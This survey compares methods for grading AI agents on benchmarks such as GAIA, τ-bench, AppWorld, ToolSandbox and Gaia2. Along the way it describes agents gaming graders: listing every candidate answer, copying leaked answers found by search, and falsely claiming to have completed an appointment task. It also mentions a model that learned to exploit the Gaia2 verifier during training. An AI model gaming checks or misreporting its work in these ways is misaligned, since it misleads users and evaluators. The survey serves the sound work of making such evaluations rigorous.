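*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and uses it to audit ten benchmarks, including WebArena, where agents work on self-hosted websites such as a shop. WebArena grades some answers by exact match, some by searching the reply for the reference text and some with an LLM judge. The text search ignores everything else in the reply, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

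The judge made mistakes too. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge accepted it.

Zhu and colleagues say in their introduction that string-matching problems inflate WebArena scores by 5.2%. In their detailed findings, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attribute the inflation to the LLM judge as well. String matching may therefore account for only part of the 5.2%, which is itself the top of that range.

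Strict matching causes the opposite error, rejecting answers that are correct except for their format. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. One GAIA question asks "how many thousand hours" a journey to the Moon would take at a marathon runner's pace, then says to round to the nearest 1,000 hours. An agent that gives the correct figure in hours rather than thousands of hours fails, although it has done the same research.

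Questions that state the answer format and have answers that are hard to guess can prevent most of these errors. GAIA met both requirements in the audit. But precise questions can sound unnatural, as Mialon and colleagues acknowledge. A real user would leave details out, and a good assistant would then cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one, neither of which exact match can grade.

LLM judges are more flexible about format, but they make scores harder to compare. For the WebArena results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the original GPT-4 judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judge's prompt. Opus 4.6's score of 68.0% is therefore not strictly comparable with scores from the original judge.

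### Wrong reference answers

Even perfect matching fails if the reference answer is wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research, and concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully.

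The effect on an agent's score is easy to estimate. Let *p* be the share of questions that the agent answers correctly, *e* the share with wrong reference answers, and *q* the chance that the agent gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If errors in the reference answers are unrelated to difficulty,

measured score = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *q*

With *e* = 0.29, an agent that is always right (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) scores 71%. An agent that scores 85% on these questions must have given some of the same wrong answers as the question writers, either because it shares their misconceptions or because it has seen their answers. The 71% figure is approximate, since an answer that conflicts with a published paper is not always wrong.

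More careful checking can fix this problem, and FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. GAIA's questions are easier to check because they rarely require expert knowledge.

### Answers that go stale

Because web pages can change after a benchmark's release, GAIA's question writers tried to use stable sources and often named a version, such as Wikipedia as it stood in 2022. Naming a version helps only while that version remains available.

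Live search results also differ between runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives this as one reason an agent may answer the same GAIA question correctly in one run and wrongly in another. Some of the variation in an agent's score therefore comes from the web rather than the model.

OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, checks the computer's state instead of a final answer, but some of its tasks depend on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

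BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp, has agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of the web. Every agent then has the same evidence available, but the test no longer covers the difficulties of the live web, such as pages that fail to load.

### Answers that leak

An agent that searches the web may find the benchmark's answers there, a problem that Scale AI's *Search time Contamination* describes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this problem on six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose traces they could read, and used another model to check whether the pages it opened revealed the answer.

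On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it read a leaked answer and 79% of the time immediately afterwards. (Steps where it had no provisional answer yet counted as wrong.)

A leaked answer doesn't always raise an agent's score, because the agent might have answered correctly without it. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, MedQA, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

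Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no links to benchmark-related sites. However, the questions without such links may have been harder. The researchers detected leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise the score by about two points at most.

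Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores are smaller still. An improved check found three more cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached an answer by unintended means, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly.

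A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a researched answer from one copied from a leak. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked certain websites, had a model review every trace for signs of cheating, and checked the flagged ones by hand. GAIA relies on keeping its test answers private. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports results on GAIA's 165 public questions, whose answers are online, so it includes an audit of the agent's traces.

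### Answers from memory or luck

An agent may also know an answer without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by giving models BrowseComp questions without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search tools, the two models had almost the same average score, 60.4% and 61.4%. These final scores don't show that MiniMax depended much less on searching.

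The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of these without tools. With tools, MiniMax scored 28.0% and DeepSeek 38.3%. People solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of the new questions, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores.

A second experiment, which is harder to interpret, let models search a collection of documents with all the evidence for the right answers removed. Their average pass@4 fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But the collection still contained documents chosen to mislead, so an agent that relied on its sources over its memory would also do badly.

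Whether an answer came from memory or from search matters to a developer who wants to know how well an agent searches, and to a user asking about last week's news, though someone who just wants an answer may not care. Questions about recent facts help separate the two until newer models learn those facts in training. Running every model once without tools shows which questions it can answer from memory, and any benchmark can add this check with little effort.

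Exact match makes a blind guess unlikely to succeed, but an agent can still get the right answer by luck after doing only part of the work. Suppose the question asks which city most of the user's friends live in, and the answer is Paris. An agent that checks only the first ten friends will often answer correctly. Question writers can make this less likely by also asking for the exact number of friends who live there.

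### What an answer can't show

GAIA has no tasks that require an agent to book, send or delete anything. This avoids the most serious weakness of final-answer grading, which is that an agent can pass by reporting an action it never took, such as booking a flight.

A clever question can sometimes get around this. Mialon and colleagues suggest asking a system to make a series of changes to an image and then answer a question about the result, which it could answer only if it had made the changes correctly. A benchmark could also ask for the flight's confirmation number. A correct number would be good evidence that a booking exists, but it would not show that the agent chose the right date. To check the date, the grader would have to look up the booking, which means checking the state as well as the final answer.

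However the question is worded, the final answer won't show everything else the agent did. Suppose an agent messages each of the user's friends to ask where they live. It may name the right city and pass a final-answer grader, even though the user now has to explain the messages. Gaia2 would fail this run because its verifier also checks for extra write actions. Asking the agent to list its side effects would not solve the problem, since the list would also be unverified.

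### GAIA scores in 2026

The top score on GAIA's official leaderboard is 93.36%, from an entry by CustomGPT.ai dated 3 June 2026. The system scored 97.85% on the easiest of the three levels and 87.76% on the hardest. (The company's own post, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), gives 89.80% for the hardest level, or 44 of 49 questions. Only that figure is consistent with the overall score of 281 out of 301.)

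This is slightly above the 92% that human annotators scored in 2023, but it does not show that the system is better than people. With 301 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, as large as the gap between the two scores. The next two entries on Steel.dev's list, which runs to April 2026, both scored 92.36%, which is three fewer correct answers. Teams can also submit several versions of a system, and the best of many scores usually owes something to luck.

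The leading entries combine models from several companies, so their scores don't measure any one model. CustomGPT.ai built a scaffold around existing models, with repeated checks of each step and fallback methods for fetching web pages, and reports spending about $30,000 over five months. Simpler set-ups score much lower. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested models in two general-purpose scaffolds on the public questions, where Claude Opus 4 reached 64.8%. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* lists an agent that scored 74.7%. Some of the difference comes from the models' ages and the choice of questions rather than the scaffold.

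"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" (2023) said that solving the benchmark would be a milestone in AI research. Scores near the ceiling show that a well-built system can find facts in web pages and files, combine them over many steps and report the result precisely. Because the answers are private, the systems are unlikely to have simply copied them, although some of the facts may come from the models' memory.

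GAIA scores provide little evidence about how agents handle tasks that change their environment. In 2026, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 still failed more than a third of its attempts at Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios. GAIA is also no longer much use for ranking the best systems, because the top entry missed only 20 questions, and some of those may be ambiguous or depend on web pages that no longer exist.

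## Grading what the agent changed

State-based verification can catch the false reports and unwanted side effects that final-answer grading misses. Its two forms, final-state comparison and write-action matching, can produce different grades when an agent reaches the right result through unexpected actions.

### Comparing databases in τ-bench

Each task in τ-bench includes a reference sequence of tool calls that would satisfy the simulated customer. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited the benchmark's grader, which works as follows:

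1. When the conversation ends, the grader computes a hash of the database. A hash is a short code calculated from all the contents, so identical databases have the same hash and different ones almost certainly don't.
2. The grader resets the database to its starting state, carries out the reference tool calls and computes a second hash.
3. It checks whether the two hashes are equal.
4. It checks whether certain required strings, such as a price, appear in what the agent said.

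The agent has to pass both checks. If H is the hash and each bracket equals 1 when its statement is true and 0 otherwise,

result = [H(agent's database) = H(reference database)] × [all required strings appear]

The grader never compares the agent's tool calls with the reference calls. An agent can look up an order five times, make changes in a different sequence or correct a mistake, and still pass. τ-bench uses the reference calls only to produce the database for comparison, although Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ToolSandbox* that it requires the agent to match "a single predetermined sequence" of actions.

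*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a single check of the end state does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. An agent that asks the customer for the same order number four times can still get full marks.

The required strings cover requests for information, which don't change the database. If a string is wrong, the grader can fail a correct answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which the customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two flights remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The database matched the reference, but the grader failed the run because the answer didn't contain the required string "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

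Reporting the checks separately makes such cases easier to find. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses three measures for τ²-bench: whether the agent conveyed the required information, whether the final database was correct, and what share of the expected actions it carried out. A run with a correct database and a failed communication check is a good candidate for human review.

Other benchmarks rely less on the agent's words. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a 507-case test of business workflows. Its verifier compares the final database with a correct version in every case, and also applies a yes-or-no criterion to the agent's reply in only 30 cases.

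*OfficePrism* (2026) also uses the database to detect reasoning errors. In some of its office tasks, the agent must first work out what to write, so a mistake in its reasoning leads to a wrong entry. The benchmark checks the type of each stored value as well. In one run, everything the user could see looked correct, and the only error was the type of a stored field. A number saved as text, for instance, may look right on the screen but break a later calculation.

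Exact comparison works well for order numbers, dates and prices, but not for free text. Two agents that send the same news to the same person will rarely use identical words, and a single different character changes the hash. Some other values, such as the time the agent saved a record, also differ between correct runs. The designer has to exclude such fields or use a more flexible test.

### Writing tests for each task

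AppWorld uses hand-written tests instead of a complete reference database. According to *ProST* (2025), a study of small language models that uses the benchmark, AppWorld has 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. The agent writes code to complete each task, about 50 lines on average. The tests then check the final state of the database using several assertions, which are statements that must be true if the agent did the task correctly.

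Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Maria $20 on Venmo for dinner. The assertions could require a new $20 payment to Maria but allow any note, so "dinner" and "thanks for last night!" would both pass.

These assertions would also pass an agent that paid Maria and then sent $50 to someone else. AppWorld therefore also tests for unexpected changes, which it calls collateral damage.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) shows how much harm a verifier can miss without such tests. On one task in a business system, three models caused damage in 20 runs. In 18 of these, the agent left the record's status alone but edited other fields, such as the description or the implementation plan. The benchmark's verifier passed all 18 because it checked only the fields that the goal mentioned. Comparing the whole state before and after the run exposed the damage.

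*Agent-Diff* (2026) builds this comparison into the verdict. If *S*₀ is the state before the run and *S*₁ the state after it, the verifier first lists every difference:

Δ*S* = Diff(*S*₀, *S*₁)

The list contains every record that the agent added, deleted or updated. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, the values to look for and how many changes should match. For the payment to Maria, the assertion would require one added record in the payments table, with Maria as the recipient and $20 as the amount.

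The verifier also fails the run if Δ*S* contains a change that no assertion explains, except in fields that the designer chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The $50 payment would fail the run even though the designer never thought of it. A designer who had to list forbidden changes one by one would probably miss some.

This kind of verification works even when agents have no named tools. In *LegacyWorld* (2026), agents click through old Windows programs, including software for dental practices. For tasks that change patient records, the verifier compares the database before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes. It checks some other tasks by inspecting files or open windows. The verifier can't detect damage to anything it doesn't monitor.

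Checking the state before the run also catches tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, such as a request to create a customer record that already exists. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) make this check.

Simulated apps take a lot of work to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld, which took 14 months and about 60,000 lines of code for the simulator and 40,000 for the benchmark. The paper proposes having a language model read the trace and infer what the database would contain. This saves most of the engineering, but the verifier relies on a model's estimate of the state, which can be wrong.

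### Milestones and minefields

ToolSandbox's verifier checks events during the run as well as the state. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text while the phone's mobile service is off. Lu and colleagues define four milestones, the events that have to happen:

1. The settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
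3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of the earlier milestones.
4. The message database contains a text to the right number, with roughly the expected wording.

The first and last of these describe the state, while the other two describe tool calls.

ToolSandbox saves a copy of its databases at every turn. The verifier gives each possible pairing of a milestone and a turn a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the set of pairings that keeps the milestones in a permitted order and has the highest average similarity, and uses that average as the score.

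An agent can therefore earn partial credit. If it turns on mobile service and finds the contact but never sends the text, it scores 0.5, assuming the last two similarities are zero. The task has failed for the user, but the developer learns how far the agent got. In another scenario, the milestones showed that GPT-4o had fixed the phone's settings and requested the current location before it ran out of turns.

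The verifier detects minefields, the events that must not happen, in the same way, and multiplies the milestone score by zero if it finds one:

final score = milestone score × [minefield score = 0]

In one example, the agent has to calculate a time difference but has no tool for finding the current time. Calling the tool that subtracts two times is a minefield, because the agent would have to invent the current time. GPT-4 made one up, called the tool and scored zero.

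An agent can also avoid minefields because it is bad at calling tools. Mistral 7B averaged only 29.8 out of 100 across all scenarios, against 73.0 for GPT-4o, but it scored 76.8 on scenarios with missing tools or information, where GPT-4o scored 42.0. Mistral often failed to call tools when it should have, so it rarely called a forbidden one. Lu and colleagues describe its high score as a side effect of this failure. Scores on impossible tasks are easier to interpret next to scores on similar tasks that are possible.

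ToolSandbox can also check whether the agent changed a particular database between two milestones. This detects unwanted changes, but only in the databases and periods that the scenario's author chose.

Unlike Gaia2's verifier, ToolSandbox can require read actions. In the texting scenario, an agent that found the phone number in an old message instead of the contact list would miss the second milestone. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each type of data one main search tool. They still say the benchmark is hard to expand, because writing milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision.

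### How the ARE Verifier works

Gaia2 uses write-action matching, and its verifier, the ARE Verifier, ignores read actions. Based on the descriptions in *ARE* and Meta's documentation, the algorithm has six steps:

1. **Count the write actions.** For each write tool, the agent must have made exactly as many calls as the recorded solution contains. Otherwise, the run fails immediately. (One setting can allow extra messages to the user.)
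2. **Sort the oracle actions.** The verifier arranges them so that each one comes after all the actions it depends on in the event graph.
3. **Find a match.** For each oracle action in turn, the verifier looks for an agent action that uses the same tool and doesn't already have a match. It then compares the arguments of the two calls.
4. **Check the order.** If the oracle action depends on others, the agent actions that match those must have happened earlier in the run.
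5. **Check the timing.** If the scenario specifies a delay, the action must fall within the tolerance window.
6. **Decide.** If any oracle action has no match, the run fails. If they all have one, it passes.

The count in the first step also helps detect unwanted changes. To pass it, the agent must make exactly as many write actions as there are oracle actions, and each agent action can match only one oracle action. If every oracle action has a match, no agent action is left over, so the agent can't have sent an extra email or deleted an extra contact.

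The comparison in the third step depends on the argument. Exact checks cover values such as the ID of the email the agent is replying to, and they allow for harmless differences such as the order of an email's recipients. An LLM judge compares flexible arguments such as the text of a message. It receives the user's request and both versions, and follows guidelines specific to the tool.

According to Meta, the verifier skips the judge when the two versions are identical. Otherwise it can run several narrow checks, such as whether an email has the right signature or still contains a placeholder like "[Your Name]", and the text must pass all of them. After a model learned to exploit the verifier in training, the researchers added a check that messages make sense overall. In their tests, the finished verifier matched human labels on 98% of runs.

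The platform also uses these matches while a scenario is running. For example, a scenario may include a friend's reply to an email that the agent sends. The scenario's author can't know that email's ID in advance because the app creates the ID during the run. The platform therefore takes the ID from the agent action that matched the oracle action and attaches the reply to that email.

The verifier settles each match before looking for the next, so it could occasionally fail a correct run. For example, the recorded solution and the agent might both send Omar two texts, one with the time of a meeting and one with the time and the address. If the judge matches the agent's longer text to the recorded short one, only the agent's short text remains to match the recorded long one. It lacks the address, so the run fails, although the opposite pairing would have worked. ToolSandbox avoids this by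 searching for the best overall set of pairings.

### Five ways to move a dentist appointment

Imagine a phone with a dentist appointment in the calendar on Wednesday at 3 pm. The user writes, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday at the same time, then text Omar the new time." The agent can add and delete calendar entries but can't edit them. The recorded solution has four write actions:

- Delete the Wednesday entry.
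- Add an entry for Friday at 3 pm.
- Text Omar the new time, after both calendar changes.
- Tell the user that everything is done, after the text.

Five agents attempt the task, and all end with the same message: "Your appointment is now on Friday at 3 pm, and I've let Omar know." The final-answer grader checks only this message. The final-state comparison ignores the IDs of new entries, the time of each save, and differences in wording that don't change the meaning.

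| What the agent did | Final answer | Final state | Write-action matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the appointment, then texted Omar | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing, but claimed success | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Added an entry on Thursday, then corrected it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Texted Omar, then moved the appointment | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Moved the appointment, then emailed Omar | Pass | Fail | Fail |

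In the correct run, the agent adds the Friday entry before it deletes the Wednesday one, while the recorded solution does the reverse. The verifier accepts this because neither calendar change depends on the other. The LLM judge also accepts "Dentist is now Fri at 3" in place of the recorded "My dentist appointment has moved to Friday at 3 pm".

The agent falsely claims to have done the task. The Wednesday entry is still in the calendar and Omar has no text, so the final state is wrong. Write-action matching fails the run at the first step because the agent made no calendar changes and sent no texts. The final-answer grader receives only the agent's claim.

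One agent deletes the Wednesday entry, adds one on Thursday by mistake, then deletes that and adds the right one. Its calendar ends up the same as in the correct run, so it passes the final-state comparison. It fails when its actions are matched against the recorded solution, because it added two entries and deleted two instead of one each.

Whether this run should fail depends on the effects of the mistake. The wrong entry was in a private calendar for a few seconds and harmed nobody, so most users would be satisfied. If the agent had invited Omar to the Thursday appointment, he might have received a confusing invitation. Final-state comparison would pass both runs if the calendar ended up the same, and matching would fail both.

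The agent made the right number of each call, and both calendar changes have a match. The text has the right recipient and content, but the agent sent it before changing the calendar, so it fails the check on order. The final-state comparison can't detect this error because it ignores when the agent saved each item. If it required those times to match exactly, almost every correct run would fail.

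The order matters because if the agent had found another appointment on Friday at 3 pm, Omar would already have had the wrong time. Nothing went wrong in this run, but an agent that regularly announces changes before making them will eventually mislead someone.

Both state-based methods fail the run in which the agent emailed Omar, because the phone has an unexpected email and lacks the expected text. This is reasonable, since the user asked for a text and Omar may not check his email before Friday. If the user had just said "let Omar know", the email would have been valid and both methods would have been wrong to reject it. A hand-written test could accept either by requiring that Omar receive the new time by text or email.

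### What write-action matching adds

In this example, the final-answer grader passes five runs, final-state comparison three and write-action matching one. The methods usually nest in this way. An agent that makes the same changes as the recorded solution, in a permitted order, should end with the same state, but an agent can also reach that state through different changes. (The nesting breaks down if the final-state comparison requires identical wording, since matching accepts a paraphrase.)

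The verifier checks the set of changes and the required parts of their order. *ARE* describes this matching as equivalent to comparing the agent's state with the correct state after every write action, but that is only approximately true. The correct run above briefly has two dentist appointments in the calendar, which never happens in the recorded solution.

The extra strictness is most useful for actions that an agent can't undo. Suppose an agent texts Omar the wrong time, deletes the text from the phone and sends a correct one. The phone may end up as it should, but Omar has received both texts. Matching fails this run because of the additional text. Meta's *Scenarios* page gives a milder example, in which an agent creates a wrong contact and then deletes it. The page recommends grading write actions partly for this reason.

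However, matching treats harmless and harmful corrections alike. In the multilingual Gaia2 study, it failed the agents that redid a guest list correctly, just as it would fail one that texted the wrong person. A designer could reduce this problem by letting agents undo certain private changes, such as calendar entries without guests, and keeping the strict count for messages and purchases.

*ARE* also argues that people find sequences of write actions easier to understand and annotate than differences between states. For the dentist task, an annotator can record the deletion, the addition and the text to Omar by performing them. Listing every field that should change would take longer and make mistakes more likely. Matching actions has this advantage only over methods where someone has to write the expected changes by hand. τ-bench is as easy to annotate, because its grader produces the correct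 state by replaying recorded actions.

### The assumption of a single solution

Matching assumes that no two write actions are equivalent, so an agent fails if it uses Messages when the recorded solution uses Chats.

If the calendar in the dentist example also had a tool for editing entries, an agent could move the appointment in one step. The user would see the same result, and final-state comparison would pass the run as long as it ignored the entry's ID. Matching would fail the run, because the agent made one edit instead of one deletion and one addition. Matching would also fail an agent that told Omar the news in two short texts instead of one.

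Precise prompts can't always prevent this, because it is more natural for a prompt to specify an app than a tool. Few people would ask an assistant to "delete the old entry and add a new one instead of editing it". The set of tools therefore matters as much as the prompt, and matching works poorly for apps that offer several ways to make the same change.

Comparing whole databases requires a similar but weaker assumption, since it allows any sequence of actions but only one final state. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight and two flights cost the same, an agent that books the one not in the reference will fail. A hand-written assertion can accept both by checking the price instead of the flight number.

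Meta's software offers some of this flexibility. A scripted version of the verifier uses no LLM judge and lets the designer set a rule for each argument, such as requiring at least one word from a list. Its verdicts are more predictable, and it can accept several values for an argument. It still requires a particular tool for each oracle action, so it wouldn't accept an edit in place of a deletion and an addition.

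A more general remedy would be to record several solutions and pass any run that matches one of them. This is practical with two or three alternatives, but the number of solutions grows quickly when a task has many independent choices. If each of five messages could go through either of two apps, there would be 2⁵ = 32 solutions to record. A test on the final state could cover them with five assertions, each accepting either app.

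### A check on part of the trace

Write-action matching only partly checks state. Froger and colleagues say that their verifier checks state changes rather than specific tool traces. This is accurate for read actions, which the agent can make in any number and order. For write actions, however, the verifier uses the trace to check which tools the agent called, how often and in what order. It ignores the rest of the trace, so an agent that reads the user's private messages for no reason can still pass.

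Matching uses the trace, so it depends on clear, correctly labelled tools. If a programmer mislabelled the tool for deleting contacts as a read tool, the verifier would ignore every deletion. A comparison of states would still show that the contacts were gone.

Matching actions is also hard when agents don't work through named tools. An agent that operates a program with a mouse may need 30 clicks to change one record, and an agent that writes code can change 100 records with one command. In both cases, the resulting changes are much easier to compare than the actions, so comparing final states is more practical for benchmarks like LegacyWorld, and for AppWorld, where agents write code.

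Gaia2's simulated phone changes while the agent works. In the Noise split, taking three minutes longer adds about 30 irrelevant events to the phone's history. Comparing the whole phone with a reference copy would count these as differences unless the verifier first removed every change the agent hadn't caused. Matching avoids this step because it considers only the agent's own actions.

A designer could also combine the two methods by applying a final-state comparison to the same runs that the ARE Verifier grades. Runs that passed the comparison but failed the Verifier would mostly contain corrected mistakes, changes made in the wrong order or valid alternatives that the annotator had not recorded. A person could review only those runs and decide which should have failed.

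## Judging the trace with a language model, compared with checking state

Checking state requires a simulated database or a carefully recorded solution. Every run leaves a trace without that preparation, so a designer may grade the trace instead, either by comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence or by giving the trace to a language model with a list of criteria.

### Matching a reference sequence

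The strictest form of matching passes an agent only if it makes the same calls as the reference, in the same order. This catches skipped steps but fails agents that take another valid route. Five independent look-ups can happen in 5! = 120 orders, and the reference contains only one of them.

A less strict form gives partial credit for similarity. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses such a score as a quarter of a training reward. The score is based on the edits needed to turn the agent's sequence of calls into the reference. Adding, removing or replacing a call counts as 1, and using the right tool with different arguments counts as 0.5. The score is e⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the total.

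Suppose the reference looks up Omar in Contacts, adds an appointment to the calendar and texts him. An agent that finds his number in an old message instead does the job correctly, but it scores e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 because it replaced one call. An agent that looks him up in Contacts but texts the wrong person scores higher, at e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61. The score makes more sense in Elkoussy and Perez's tasks, where the user prescribes the steps.

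### An LLM judge on 450 Gaia2 runs

An LLM judge can recognise that an old message is a good enough source for a phone number. To find out how accurate such a judge is, Froger and colleagues compared one with the ARE Verifier on 450 Gaia2 runs. People had labelled each run with the correct verdict. The judge received all the agent's actions and the criteria, including the required order, timing and argument checks. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

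| Verifier | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Agreement is the share of runs where the verdict matches the label. Precision is the share of passed runs that were true successes, and recall is the share of true successes that passed.

These figures are enough to estimate the counts behind them. Let *S* be the number of true successes. The judge failed 0.17*S* of them. Since only 53% of the runs it passed were successes, it also passed 0.83*S* × (1/0.53 − 1) ≈ 0.736*S* failures. Its errors make up 28% of the 450 runs, or 126, so

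0.17*S* + 0.736*S* = 126, which gives *S* ≈ 139.

| | True success | True failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 115 | 102 |
| **Judge fails** | 24 | 209 |

(This is a calculation from rounded figures, not a published count. Rounding could move the number of successes by about five in either direction.)

The agents succeeded in about 31% of the runs, but the judge's verdicts would give a success rate of 48%. Those verdicts matched the labels 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% a verifier would get by marking every run as a failure.

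The judge's errors would also make agents look more alike. It passed 83% of the successes and about 33% of the failures. If those rates held for every agent, an agent with a true success rate of *s* would score

0.83*s* + 0.33(1 − *s*) = 0.33 + 0.50*s*

An agent that never succeeded would score 33%, and a 20-point lead would shrink to 10 points.

### How fair the Gaia2 comparison is

Both methods used the same model and criteria, so differences in these can't explain the gap in their results. The experiment shows that a judge does much better when code handles everything except the flexible arguments. Because the ARE Verifier also contains an LLM judge, the experiment doesn't show that benchmarks should avoid judges.

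The labels may also favour the ARE Verifier, because they record the verdict a verifier should give under Gaia2's rules. Those rules fail runs in which the agent made a harmless mistake and corrected it, so some of the judge's 102 false passes may be runs that would have satisfied the user.

Froger and colleagues also adjusted the ARE Verifier's prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, but they describe the judge as a simple baseline. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the verifier with the same prompts, agreement fell to 0.96 and recall to 0.89. The verifier therefore depends only slightly on the choice of model. The experiment doesn't show how well a stronger model would do as the only judge.

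### Coded checks and screenshots in OpenComputer

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, spreadsheets and drawing tools. A coding agent wrote the programs that check each task by reading the application's files, settings and databases directly.

The researchers asked people to grade 120 completed runs, then graded the same runs with the coded checks and with an LLM judge. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%) and the judge on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the coded checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Tasks average about seven items, and an agent must satisfy all of them to pass, so one misgraded item can change the verdict.

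The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence, then scored each item from the screenshots of those steps. It could request more screenshots. Many of its mistakes involved details that are hard to see on a screen, such as an agent typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

Both methods used the same checklist, but the coded checks read the contents of the cells directly, while the judge had to infer them from screenshots. The result shows that state is better evidence than screenshots for these tasks, but not that code is better than a language model at interpreting the same evidence.

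The choice of tasks also favoured checking by program, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that their programs couldn't fully check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. A language model judge with a screenshot might do better at this.

The coded checks also needed repairs before they reached 94%. An earlier version agreed with people on about 85% of the same 120 tasks, only six points more than the judge. The researchers looked for faults by running an agent on 450 simple tasks and comparing the coded verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the coded checks were wrong on 76 of these. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76, so some of the final checks' accuracy came from using a language model to find their errors.

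### Better evidence and better judges

A language model judge can miss safety violations even when it has all the evidence. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the whole transcript, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the benchmark's coded rules had found. When it also received the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The coded rules only matched the arguments of tool calls, but the judge couldn't apply them reliably and sometimes excused the agent's behavior.

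Other judges have done much better. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, compared four LLM judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 runs. All four agreed substantially with the people. The strictest judge passed 2 of the 56 runs that the people had failed, while another passed about 10. The people agreed with one another on 89% of runs, so no judge could match all three on every run.

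Judges can also be far too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), an LLM judge assessed whether agents had followed written policies. It reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people reported them in 20%. It found 38 of the 42 real violations but also flagged 121 cases that people considered acceptable. A reader therefore can't assume that a judge's scores are too high or too low. The designer has to measure its errors on a hand-labelled sample from the same benchmark, preferably for several agents, since error rates may differ between them.

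### An audit of four benchmarks

Coded evaluators aren't always accurate either. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Main method | Runs | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
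| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge of claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge of the trace and answer | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The benchmarks with coded evaluators had a combined error rate of 16%, and those with LLM judges had one of 22%. The tasks and some of the agents differed between the two groups, so this gap is weak evidence about the methods in general. MCP-Atlas's judge had a lower error rate than BFCL's code, which sometimes failed agents over punctuation or fields unrelated to the task.

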